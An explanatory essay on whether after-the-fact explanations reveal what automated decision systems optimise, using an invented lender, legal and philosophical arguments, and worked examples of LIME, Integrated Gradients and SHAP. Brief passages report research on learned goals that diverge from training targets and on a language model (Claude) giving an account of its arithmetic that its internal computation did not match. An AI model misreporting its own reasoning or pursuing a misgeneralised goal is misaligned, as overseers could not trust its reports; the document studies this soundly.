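# Whether explanations given after the fact can recover what an automated decision system optimised

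## What a system is told to achieve, what it optimises and what it learns

An automated decision system is software that takes in facts about a case and returns a decision, or a score used to make one. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse credit, and courts use them to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Many rely on machine learning, in which a computer derives the decision rule from past cases instead of following a programmer's instructions. The resulting rule can be too large or complex for anyone to read. Organisations therefore often give a post-hoc explanation, which accounts for a decision afterwards using a procedure or text separate from the computation that made it. They also defend decisions more generally by citing the purpose for which they built or bought the system, such as efficiency or effectiveness.

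Whether either kind of account recovers what the system optimised depends on which of four things one is looking for. The stated objective is the purpose the organisation gives. The optimised target is the measurable quantity that training improved, which may be only a proxy for that purpose. The learned rule is the mapping from inputs to decisions that the trained system carries out. The fourth is a goal represented inside the model, which many systems lack. An invented lender shows how these can differ.

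### From a purpose to a number

The lender tells its customers that it uses software for efficient lending. No computer can optimise that phrase directly, so the lender's analysts have to pick something that past records contain. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) calls this step problem formulation, and gives the example of a bank that turns "creditworthiness" into the probability of a missed payment. The invented lender chooses default within twelve months of the loan, so a borrower who stops paying in month fourteen counts as a success.

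Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, point out that a lender might want the fewest defaults, the most profit, or more credit for people whom other lenders overlook. They note that a lender seeking profit may predict each applicant's expected profit instead of default. Suppose two people each want £1,000 for a year. One would pay 6% interest and has a 4% chance of default; the other would pay 20% and has a 10% chance. If the lender loses the whole £1,000 in a default, the first loan earns £17.60 on average and the second earns £80. A lender minimising defaults would choose the first applicant and a lender maximising profit would choose the second, though both could describe their lending as efficient.

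The goals of real projects can drift in the same way. During six months of fieldwork for *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), Passi and Barocas followed a company that sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted finance. The project manager wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads. Staff first took quality to mean that a given dealer would finance the person, but few dealers shared their decisions. They then turned to credit scores, which they had for only about a tenth of the leads, and only as ranges. They finally defined a good lead as someone scoring above 500. The models did little better than chance near that threshold, and the company halted the project. Afterwards a business analyst attributed the failure to the difficulty of telling low scores apart, without mentioning the original aim. This is one project at one firm, although Passi and Barocas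 saw similar dynamics in several others there.

Some purposes cannot be measured. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes a hiring algorithm that should be productive, ethical and legal, although engineers can typically optimise only productivity directly. Lipton argues that people ask for explanations because of this mismatch, when a good score on the formal target does not show whether the system achieves what they care about.

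### Training, loss and the cut-off

A model, in this setting, is a formula with adjustable numbers called weights. The lender's model takes an applicant's income, debts, repayment history and postcode, and returns a probability *p* that the applicant will default within the year. Training is the process that sets the weights. Engineers feed in old loans whose outcomes they know and grade each prediction with a loss function, a formula that turns error into a number. The lender uses log loss. With *y* = 1 for a loan that defaulted and *y* = 0 for one that did not, the loss on one loan is

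−[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)].

A predicted default probability of 10% has a log loss of 0.11 if the borrower repays and 2.30 if the borrower defaults. The training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. If 8 in every 100 borrowers with identical inputs default, the average loss for that group is −[0.08 ln *p* + 0.92 ln(1 − *p*)], where *p* is the predicted probability, and it is lowest at *p* = 0.08. Log loss therefore favours predictions that match actual default rates, whichever inputs they come from, and its formula has no term for efficiency or postcodes.

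Some systems instead learn from a reward, a number they are trained to increase. For example, a system that adjusts customers' credit limits each month could have that month's profit as its reward.

The scoring model only estimates *p*. The lender's managers add a cut-off, and the lender turns down anyone whose *p* exceeds 10%. Selbst and Barocas stress that such decision rules lie outside the model. In their illustration, one creditor rejects everyone above a 50% risk, while a local credit union sends applicants between 40% and 60% to a loan officer. A predatory lender could even use the same model, with the same target, for a very different purpose, such as finding people in underserved areas who would accept an inflated interest rate.

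### The rule that training found

Suppose an analyst submits two applications to the lender's system that match in everything except postcode. The first receives a score of 8% and the second 13%, so the lender refuses the second. No one at the lender asked the system to treat postcodes differently. It learned to do so because defaults clustered in certain districts in the old records, and putting weight on postcode lowered the training loss.

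A postcode also carries information about who lives there. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026), of the lender Upstart, notes that neutral-looking inputs such as ZIP codes, surnames and occupations can carry the same information as a protected attribute such as race. Sharma proposes a test that looks for the single most revealing value of an input, because a complex model can separate people on that value even when the input reveals little about group membership on average. The test examines only the input, so it can show what a postcode would reveal, but finding out whether the lender's system relies on postcode requires querying the system or inspecting its internals.

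The optimised target is a standard that many possible rules could meet about equally well on the old loans, and training happened to reach one of them. That learned rule may later stop serving the target. If the clustered defaults came from a factory closure and the factory reopens, the system will keep marking down the same districts until someone retrains it.

### A goal inside the model

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for, if anything. The paper uses "optimiser" only for a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented within it. A bottle cap's designer searched for a shape that would keep water in the bottle, but the cap itself runs no search, so it is not an optimiser.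 Hubinger and colleagues put ordinary image classifiers in the same category.

The lender's model belongs there too. It multiplies, adds and returns *p*. The search for a low loss took place only during training, and the finished formula contains no aim of reducing defaults. An explanation of a refusal in terms of what the model "wanted" therefore describes something that does not exist.

The lender could replace its formula with a more elaborate system, such as a language-model agent that plans its own steps, requests documents and negotiates terms. Such an agent might represent a goal, and that goal might not match the target. Hubinger and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. Throughout training, reaching doors and reaching red things earn the same reward. If the agent is then placed among blue doors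 and red objects, it could pursue either.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that no established method reliably attributes goals to agentic systems. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, navigate grid mazes to a goal square, and trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the maze from the model's internal activity. The probes identified around 70% of cells correctly and located the goal to within two squares on average. Yet when the researchers overwrote that activity at a single layer, at the positions the probes had read, the model's moves did not change. Finding information about a goal inside a model therefore does not show that the information steers the model. This test was also easier than finding an unknown goal, because the prompt had told the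 model where to go.

### Opacity and access

A system is opaque to people when they receive its decisions but have little idea how or why it reached them. Selbst and Barocas distinguish several reasons for this. The operator may keep the model secret. The model may be inscrutable, with rules so numerous and interdependent that full disclosure would not help. Or it may be nonintuitive, meaning that people can read a rule without being able to explain why it should hold, as when a choice of web browser predicts how long an employee will stay.

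What an outsider can learn about a system depends on their access to it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to choose inputs and see outputs. That is enough to expose the lender's postcode effect if the auditor thinks of varying the postcode, but no auditor can try every combination of inputs. White-box access adds the model's internal numbers. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, source code, design documents and internal test results.

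The lender's optimised target, log loss on twelve-month default, belongs to the last of these, and the finished weights do not record it. However, definitions of white-box access vary. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes the training procedure and source code, so an auditor who reports white-box access may or may not have seen the target. The same paper treats black-box access as the minimum an audit needs, on the grounds that its results reflect how the system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues are warier of black-box access because a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the outputs on them without fixing the underlying flaw.

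### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) provides the standard definitions. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the worst case may be when someone, such as a judge reading a reoffending score, acts on a plausible but unfaithful explanation. They argue that human approval cannot measure faithfulness, because a person who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model loses something.

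The invented lender could easily produce the bad case. It tells the refused applicant that her debts were too high for her income, and she believes this familiar reason. But the system would still refuse her if she halved her debts, and it would accept her if she moved two streets away, into the next postcode.

In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the model Claude was asked how it had added 36 and 59, and it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. But researchers who traced its internal computation found two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other determining its last digit. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic. The tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so this account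 is partial, but it doesn't support Claude's claim that it carried the 1.

People are poor at noticing such substitutions. Selbst and Barocas discuss a well-known image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. While writing about it, they disagreed about which animal appeared with the snow and had to look it up. They concluded that the reverse explanation would have convinced them equally well. Researchers also lack an agreed test of whether an explanation is faithful to a model's decision process. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because researchers cannot observe that process directly and the proxies they use rest on different assumptions.

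### The question

The question is whether someone with a decision, an explanation of it and a given level of access to the system can identify the stated objective, optimised target, learned rule or represented goal behind the decision, and rule out the alternatives. The answer may differ for each of the four.

Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the learned rule can leave the target unknown. An explanation might give the exact effect of postcode on the lender's scores. The lender's engineers minimised default, but they could have reached the same rule by maximising profit, if debts in low-scoring postcodes cost more to collect, or by training the model to copy earlier loan officers who avoided the same streets. The explanation would be correct in all three cases, so it could not show which target the engineers had chosen. Selbst and Barocas argue more generally that knowing the rules,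 even well enough to predict every output, does not explain why these are the rules.

Selbst and Barocas cite a medical model that associated asthma with a lower risk of death from pneumonia. The researchers who inspected the model had read this rule correctly, and the pattern was real. It arose from something outside the model, because patients with asthma went to hospital earlier and were treated faster. To find explanations of this kind, Selbst and Barocas look to records of how a system was developed, including the targets its team considered and rejected. The organisation under scrutiny supplies these records, so a reader still has to check them against the code and the data.

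Several kinds of evidence bear on the question, and they reach different levels:

- Philosophical argument can settle whether a design explanation, which accounts for a system by the goal its makers built it for, also explains a single decision.
- Proofs about explanation methods set limits that no care in using them can overcome. The main methods are feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution, and counterfactual explanation, which names changes that would have altered the outcome.
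- Research on inferring objectives from behaviour can show how far choices alone narrow down a target or a goal.
- Faithfulness tests compare an explanation with what the model does when someone alters its inputs or internals. They concern the learned rule and say little about the purpose behind it.
- In experiments with planted rules and objectives, researchers train a known answer into a model and see whether an explanation finds it. This allows a direct check, though a planted rule may be easier or harder to find than one that arose unprompted.
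- Experiments on language models' accounts of their own decisions can reveal whether those accounts mention the factors that changed the answer.
- Reconstructions of systems in use show what outsiders have recovered with the access they could get, usually without a full answer to check against.
- Legal duties to give reasons determine which of the four levels a refused applicant can expect to hear about at all.

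## The argument that a stated objective explains each decision

A bank that cannot say how its software weighed a loan application can still say what the software is for. On one view, this purpose explains why an applicant was refused, because the bank uses the software to lend efficiently and the refusal was therefore an instance of efficient lending. People accept explanations of this kind for ordinary devices. Someone who asks why the heating came on is usually satisfied to hear that the thermostat keeps the room at 22°C, without hearing about the wiring. Philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers have developed serious versions of this argument for opaque software, but most of them defend a narrower claim than that the software's purpose explains each individual decision.

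### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Zerilli's *Explaining machine learning decisions* sets out the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three "stances", or strategies for predicting and explaining what a thing does. Dennett's favourite illustration was a chess computer. From the physical stance, an observer applies the laws of physics to the machine's material parts, calculating the flow of electrons after each keypress. From the design stance, the observer ignores the material and reasons from how the parts are meant to work, following millions of lines of code. Either method could predict the next move very accurately but would take an enormous amount of time. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the computer as a rational agent that wants to win and knows the rules and the position. The observer lists the legal moves, perhaps 20 or 30, ranks them from wisest to most foolish,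 and expects one of the top four.

Dennett considers it justified to treat the computer as wanting to win if doing so makes its behaviour easier to predict, whether or not the computer contains such a desire. The lack of any represented aim in a lender's formula therefore does not refute the argument.

A bigger difficulty is that attributing a goal to a system predicts little about its decisions outside chess. The rules of chess define winning exactly, and a good player can rank moves against that goal without looking inside the machine. Nobody can rank loan applicants knowing only that the lender wants to lend efficiently. Ranking them also requires knowing which facts about an applicant are associated with default, and the system's version of that knowledge is its learned rule.

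### Explaining a system by its design

Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, starts from the premise that people build software for a purpose and that someone has to judge it fit for that purpose before using it. The simplest way to understand a system is therefore to ask what its makers designed it to do, how, and why they chose that design over others. Kroll calls this intensional understanding and pairs it with extensional understanding, which comes from measuring inputs, outputs and outcomes. With both available, Kroll argues, no system is wholly inscrutable, and when outsiders cannot understand one, the cause is the power of those who control it.

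Kroll makes this claim about systems and does not extend it to each output. He accepts that it is hard to tell why an advertising system showed a particular person a particular advertisement, and he opposes an individual right to explanation. He also warns that explanations can become "just-so" stories that make a mistaken idea more believable.

Kroll acknowledges that his account has a gap, because organisations too often apply learning methods to data without considering what the results should capture or what the system is for. He calls this malpractice, and says that understanding such a system may take careful experiments or new data. The criticism seems fair, but it does not give the system a purpose. If nobody decided what a system was for, any purpose the organisation announces later is a post-hoc explanation.

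Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, specify what an organisation would have to publish to give a design explanation. A design explanation of a chair, for example, might cite comfort as the reason for the shape of the seat. For an algorithm, they divide the necessary information into three parts. Value transparency covers the goal and, where this is not obvious, why and for whom it is valuable. Translation transparency covers how the designers turned that goal into something measurable. Performance transparency covers how they tested the system and what the results were.

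Their example is a stadium whose owners are considering face recognition at the gates. The goal is to prevent a terrorist attack, fairly and without too much disruption. To translate this goal into an objective for the system, the vendor declares that admitting a terrorist is exactly as bad as turning away an innocent spectator, and trains the system to maximise the share of classifications it gets right. The vendor defines fairness as equal false-positive and false-negative rates across legally defined race and gender groups. To document performance, it publishes those rates, describes its training and test data, and states the conditions in which the system works best.

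Loi and colleagues add a fourth requirement, consistency, which means proving that the organisation applied the same rule to everyone. This is technically possible even when the rule stays hidden. They call the four requirements together design publicity, which is meant to let the public debate whether the decisions are justified.

Value transparency discloses the stated objective, and translation transparency discloses the target that was optimised. Neither describes the rule the system learned, and performance figures measure only how well that rule serves the target.

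### The legal version

In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, Coglianese and Lehr (2019) apply similar reasoning to US government agencies. They imagine the Federal Aviation Administration using machine learning to forecast how risky each would-be commercial pilot is. They concede that the agency could not explain in a conventional, intuitive way why any one person did or did not get a licence, but they conclude that a high-level explanation of how the algorithm functions is "both possible and legally sufficient".

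Much of this conclusion depends on the objective function, their term for the loss or reward function. Under the weakest constitutional test, which requires only that a rational basis could support the government's action, they think an agency need disclose only the outcome it predicts and the objective function. In their view, these reveal the goal and show that the algorithm pursued it. To satisfy due process when it decides an individual's case, an agency should also give the person the data it held about her, the algorithm's error rate on test data, and evidence that the software ran without glitches. When courts review whether an agency acted arbitrarily, the agency must justify its choice of outcome and objective function, including the trade-offs they contain, and validate the result.

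Coglianese and Lehr support this forecast with a case about beluga whales in Alaska. A federal court upheld an agency's conventional statistical model of extinction after considering its peer review and its fit to the observed population, without examining why the model performed well. They also compare an algorithm to a thermometer. An official who penalises someone for storing food at an unsafe temperature must show that the thermometer is accurate and that the inspector used it properly. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a thermometer measures the temperature that the food rule limits, while a risk score estimates an event that has not happened and, for most people who receive a high score, may never happen.

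Coglianese and Lehr's argument concerns whether an agency may lawfully use a system. It is persuasive on that question, though some laws, such as American credit statutes, require reasons for individual refusals. It is a less reliable guide to what the system optimised. In a footnote, they observe that an objective function may include extra terms that push predictions in particular ways, and that a contractor might treat these terms as trade secrets. They suggest removing such terms before publication, since the remainder would still show whether the goal was legitimate. The published objective would then omit some of the terms that shaped the decisions.

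### Explanations that track behaviour

Zerilli, unlike Kroll, defends explanations of single decisions. Critics such as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin want interpretable models for high-stakes decisions because post-hoc explanations do not match the original model. Zerilli replies that an explanation can depart from the mechanism and still let people assess a decision. It must be brief, ideally citing beliefs and desires as people do when they explain their own actions. It must also track the system's behaviour well enough for people to predict outputs for new inputs significantly better than chance.

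Zerilli argues partly by comparing machines with human officials. When a council bans tall buildings, residents expect to hear the two or three considerations that mattered to the majority, and would gain nothing from scans of the councillors' brains. Brains are at least as opaque as neural networks, so Zerilli sees no general reason to demand more from a machine that does an official's job. He also argues that if the factors in an explanation really led to the decision, the same factors should produce the same outcome again, which an observer can check.

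He illustrates this with a tool that scores prisoners for risk. Suppose it rates prisoners as high risk if they are over 21 and their offence scores above 8 out of 10 for seriousness, or if they have too many past episodes. It rates them as low risk if they have behaved well. An observer who knows this can predict that a well-behaved 18-year-old first offender whose offence scores 7 will be rated low risk. Or suppose the tool associated criminality with Hispanic heritage and with having a sibling convicted for union picketing. Knowing that would be enough to challenge a high score in court, regardless of how the network calculated it.

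In these examples, the purpose explains almost nothing about the decisions. Zerilli concedes that a risk tool's "desire" to assign a risk score is trivial beside its "beliefs", the generalisations it acquired in training. Those generalisations make up the learned rule, so his defence, if it succeeds, supports explaining a decision by an approximation of that rule but not by the stated objective.

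He also limits the defence. Deeper explanations are necessary when the short one does not predict reliably, when even experts cannot make sense of a correlation, and when engineers have to repair a malfunction. If many inputs contribute about equally, no short list of them will predict well. He proposes that predictions from a machine's explanations should be at least as accurate as those from human officials' explanations, but admits that it may be impossible to measure how faithful the human explanations are.

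An explanation might cite race when the model uses only age and criminal history, which can act as proxies for race. Zerilli calls such an explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicts the model's scores. It may well help someone looking for discrimination. But it is false as a description of the rule the model learned, so an explanation can predict the scores without being faithful to the model.

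Zerilli also treats good faith as a safe assumption, because supervised learning systems are not sophisticated enough to have ulterior motives. That may be true of the networks he discusses, but the reasoning does not apply to the organisation that chooses which explanation to send.

### From a good policy to a single refusal

One could defend the claim that the purpose explains each decision by arguing that every decision is a means to the system's overall goal. Loi and colleagues find this defence problematic because decisions based on statistical predictions often fail to promote the goal. The invented lender refuses applicants with a 13% chance of default. If its estimates are right, 87 of every 100 people it refuses at that score would have repaid. Refusing those 87 prevented no defaults, even if refusing everyone at 13% serves the lender well.

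Loi and colleagues respond with an idea from the political philosopher John Rawls. If an institution's rules are just and officials apply them consistently, the outcomes are just too, including outcomes that do no good in themselves. An exception for one person would be arbitrary, as in their example of a hospital that allocates scarce treatment by lottery but skips it for the head physician's son. On this view, the refused applicant has a reason to accept her refusal, provided the lender's policy is justified and the lender treated her like everyone else.

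That is a justification, and it may be a good one, but it would be the same for every person the lender refused, so it cannot explain what in her application produced 13% instead of 8%. Loi and colleagues note that a regularly retrained system may give the same person different answers at different times, and they want organisations to announce and justify such changes. Suppose the lender refuses her in March, retrains the model, and accepts an identical application in April. The lender's purpose was efficient lending in both months, so that purpose cannot explain why the answer changed.

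The argument also depends on the purpose being translated well into a target. Loi and colleagues describe an airline that wants to predict "churn", the loss of customers. It could count customers as lost if they bring in no revenue in a given year, or only if they also do not fly. Someone who flew all year on promotional tickets counts as lost only under the first definition. Both definitions serve the same business goal, so citing that goal does not explain why the system classed this customer as lost.

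A target can also work against its purpose. If 50,000 people arrive at the stadium and one is a terrorist, a system that admits everybody classifies 49,999 of them correctly, an accuracy of 99.998%. A second system that stops the terrorist but wrongly turns away ten other people is 99.98% accurate. The vendor's declared target therefore favours the first system, which stops nobody. That system also passes the fairness test, because in every group it never stops an innocent person and always misses a terrorist. The owners could truthfully say that they installed it to prevent attacks, but this would explain none of its decisions at the gate. Loi and colleagues expect security experts to object to weighing the two errors equally, and publication would let them do so. In a real case, an American hospital algorithm used the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for their medical need.

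Even a sound translation does not determine which rule a model learns. Suppose 1,000 people apply to the invented lender, in four groups of 250. There are two candidate models. Model A has learned to refuse all applicants from the south of the city, and Model B has learned to refuse all self-employed applicants.

| Group of 250 applicants | Share who would default | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
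| Salaried, north | 4% | accepts | accepts |
| Self-employed, north | 10% | accepts | refuses |
| Salaried, south | 10% | refuses | accepts |
| Self-employed, south | 16% | refuses | refuses |

Each model accepts 500 people, of whom 35 (7%) default. The lender could publish the same goal, target and overall performance for either model, and prove that it applied that model consistently. Yet the two models make opposite decisions about every salaried southerner and every self-employed northerner. A design explanation that is true of both models cannot show why one of those people was refused.

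### Whether efficiency rules anything out

Critics can also object that a purpose such as "efficient lending" is consistent with both accepting and refusing a loan application. If a purpose fits either outcome, citing it adds no information beyond the outcome itself.

Defenders of design explanations can accept that naming the objective is not enough, and argue that other information should accompany it. If the lender publishes its target and its 10% cut-off, refusing someone who scored 8% contradicts its account. If it also publishes test results, outsiders can check whether people who score 8% default at about that rate. Loi and colleagues stress that experts, campaigners or the public can challenge every declaration in the stadium example.

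A credit model might learn that well-dressed borrowers have higher incomes and so repay more often. Kroll thinks validation should reject such a model even if the correlation is strong, because nice clothes do not create creditworthiness. This test is stricter than a check on accuracy, and it requires someone to find out what the model has learned, which the design documents alone could not show.

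Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that outsiders should not simply trust an organisation to translate its stated objective into a proxy. They treat organisations that make automated decisions as agents of the public, who may design a proxy to suit themselves and then invoke trade secrecy. They propose error profiles as a diagnostic, recording the kinds of mistakes a system makes and whom they affect. If accuracy differs between social groups, or if false positives are much more or much less common than false negatives, they would presume that the organisation owes further disclosure unless it can show otherwise. The organisation could publish its error rates and show its code only to regulators.

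An error profile would distinguish the two lending models. In the example, 435 southerners and 465 northerners would have repaid. Model A refuses all of these southerners and none of these northerners, while Model B refuses about 48% of each group. If the errors were broken down by employment instead, Model B would look extreme and Model A nearly even. The check therefore works well when someone chooses the right groups to compare. A real lender would also have to estimate these figures, since it never observes whether the people it refused would have repaid.

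So the reply succeeds when a purpose comes with a published target and detailed tests, but not when the stated purpose is just "efficiency". Organisations may not have to supply the tests. Coglianese and Lehr note that American courts usually accept an agency's decision not to validate its models.

### Justifying a decision without explaining it

Some philosophers would stop using the purpose to explain the decision. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In one of their examples, John suspects that he has a blood-borne disease and gives blood because the donation service will test it. His wish to find out explains the donation but does not justify it, because he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone at risk.

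They argue that post-hoc explanation methods are meant to give motivating reasons, the ones that led to a decision, but fail to do so, and that people affected by a decision are owed normative reasons, the ones that justify it. They compare this to a court of appeal, which typically examines the reasons in a trial judge's opinion and does not ask what moved the judge. They would ask whether an algorithm that ranks patients waiting for a kidney does so by need, likely success and expected years of life, and whether it excludes race. If 50 older white patients in poor health all ranked above 50 younger black patients in good health, they think the order would be hard to justify, whatever mechanism produced it. They conclude that people can trust a model that nobody can explain if it is reliable and justifiable.

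Babic and colleagues value justifications partly as a check on power, because an organisation that has to give a reason gives the public something to dispute. They accept that organisations can produce false justifications. Their comparison with appeals also has an exception. Evidence that the trial judge took a bribe would be relevant to an appeal, so the actual cause of a decision can matter.

Another of their examples shows how an algorithm could hide something similar. They imagine an organ-allocation algorithm that weighs all the proper factors but also cuts the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car by a tenth. They use it to show that understanding a system can destroy trust in it, because their algorithm is transparent and people notice the flaw. If it were opaque, a refused patient could receive a flawless justification that cited need and survival and never mentioned the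 car. Someone would have to recover at least part of the learned rule to show that the justification was wrong.

In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk also prefers justification, but wants citizens to set its standards through politics. Pamuk criticises the practice of telling people what they would have to change to get a better result. A child-protection system might tell parents to move house or get mental health treatment if they want to keep their child. Correct advice would give the parents some power over the outcome, but it would also give the state more power over their lives, and they could not question why those changes mattered. Pamuk instead proposes system-level justifications, which would explain to the public how a system distributes benefits and burdens and defend that distribution by politically determined standards. The public would decide what should count as efficient and who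 should bear the burdens, and an agency that claimed to be efficient would have to meet that standard.

Pamuk discusses a policy that the US State Department announced in March 2025, under which an AI tool searches foreign students' social media for support for designated terrorist groups. According to news reports, the government revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half. It did not show the students its evidence. A system-level justification would help the public decide whether such a policy should exist, but a student who believed the tool had misread a post would still need an explanation of that one decision.

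## How post-hoc methods work and what they provably cannot show

A lender that cannot explain a refusal by citing its purpose can run an explanation program on the case instead. The program takes the trained model and one applicant's details, and returns a few numbers or a sentence about what would have changed the outcome. The common methods all try to describe the rule the model learned. None takes the loss function or the lender's stated purpose as an input, so they provide evidence about what the system optimised only through what they show about that rule.

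The methods are easiest to follow on a model simple enough to check by hand. Suppose the invented lender tries out two systems that score applicants only on income, in thousands of pounds a year, with higher scores being better. The rising rule divides income by 100, so an income of 30 scores 0.3. The peaked rule gives incomes of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, with straight lines between those points. An applicant who earns 35 scores 0.4 under the peaked rule and would score less if she earned more.

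### Imitating the model with a simpler one

A global surrogate is a simple model that an analyst fits to a complex one. The analyst runs the system on many applicants, records the outputs, and trains a short decision tree or a linear formula to reproduce them. The surrogate describes how the system treats applicants overall, but it can be badly wrong when its simple form does not suit the system's rule. The peaked rule uses only income, yet a straight line fitted to it at the five incomes is flat at 0.26, because the rise and the fall cancel out. A reader would wrongly conclude that income makes no difference.

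Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, limited the imitation to the neighbourhood of a single case. Their method is called LIME, for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, and works in five steps:

1. Describe the case by parts that a person can recognise, such as the words in an email.
2. Make many altered copies of the case, each with a random selection of parts removed.
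3. Run the original model *f* on every copy.
4. Give each copy *z* a weight π(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is its distance from the original case and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
5. Find the linear model *g*, using no more than a chosen number of parts, that makes the sum of π(*z*)[*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]² over all the copies as small as possible.

The coefficients of *g* are the explanation. They show which parts of this case push the output up or down if the model is treated as linear nearby. For a numerical input such as income, this means fitting a straight line. Samples between 31 and 39 give the peaked rule a slope of −0.02 for each extra £1,000, which is correct for the applicant who earns 35. Equal weights on the five incomes from 10 to 50 give a slope of zero, as the global surrogate did. The explanation therefore depends partly on the user's choice of σ.

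LIME has exposed faults in learned rules. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation of one prediction listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that its accuracy score did not reveal.

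The method's inventors acknowledge that it has limits. If the model is highly non-linear even close to the case, no linear explanation will be faithful. The chosen parts may also be unable to express what the model responds to. For example, a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to the colour of the whole image, which no list of patches can capture. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well *g* fits the altered copies and reporting the result to the user. The random sampling also adds some uncertainty, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook.

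### Slopes, and slopes along a path

When an analyst can see inside a model, or can query it at closely spaced inputs, the simplest explanation is the gradient. It gives the slope of the output with respect to each input, ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ, which measures how fast the output would change if that input alone changed slightly. At an income of 35, the peaked rule has a gradient of −0.02 per £1,000.

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) object that a gradient can be zero for an input that mattered a great deal. Their example is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, although setting *x* to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. A credit score that rises with income up to a ceiling would behave the same way. A small pay rise would not change the score of someone well above the ceiling,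 even though her income is the reason she has the top score.

Their alternative, Integrated Gradients, compares the case *x* with a baseline *x*′, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The analyst moves in a straight line from the baseline to the case, records the gradient at many points on the way, averages these gradients, and multiplies the average by the distance that the input travelled:

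IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ] dα.

For the models Sundararajan and colleagues consider, the results for all the inputs add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), a property called completeness. The method therefore measures how much each input accounts for the difference between this output and the baseline's output. With a single input, the result is that whole difference. For the applicant who earns 35, the result under the peaked rule is +0.3 against a baseline income of 10 and −0.1 against a baseline of 30. Both figures are correct, and the sign depends on the chosen baseline.

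When several inputs interact, the path from the baseline to the input also matters. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of 0 for both and a case where they are 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number, which limits the output. A method that switches the inputs on one at a time, in every possible order, gives each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one result to the other is somewhat subjective. They argued that Integrated Gradients was the only method of its kind to satisfy certain axioms, but other researchers found counterexamples. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, have since provided sets of axioms that do single it out.

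### Dividing the difference from the average

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, is probably the best-known method of feature attribution. It borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a way of dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the inputs are the team and the output is the winnings. The first step is to define *v*(*S*), the average output when the inputs in the set *S* keep the applicant's values and the others vary as they do among a group of baseline applicants. The score of input *i* among *n* inputs is then

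φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i* added) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves *i* out. In words, the analyst reveals the applicant's details one at a time, notes how much the expected output moves when input *i* appears, and averages that movement over every order in which the details could appear. The scores answer the question of how each input helped to move the expectation from the average output to this applicant's output.

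Lundberg and Lee prove that only one set of scores has three desirable properties. The scores and the average output must sum to the model's output, and an absent input must score zero. An input's score must also not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are. They also show that LIME produces the same scores if the analyst replaces its distance weights with weights from a particular formula.

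With only one input, the Shapley formula reduces to the applicant's score minus the average score. If five baseline applicants earn £10,000, £20,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £50,000, they score 0.1 to 0.5 under the rising rule, with an average of 0.3. An applicant who earns £30,000 also scores 0.3, so her SHAP value for income is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. Yet income is the lender's only criterion, and another £10,000 would raise her score to 0.4. The zero means her income did not move her score away from the average, but a reader could easily take it to mean her income did not count.

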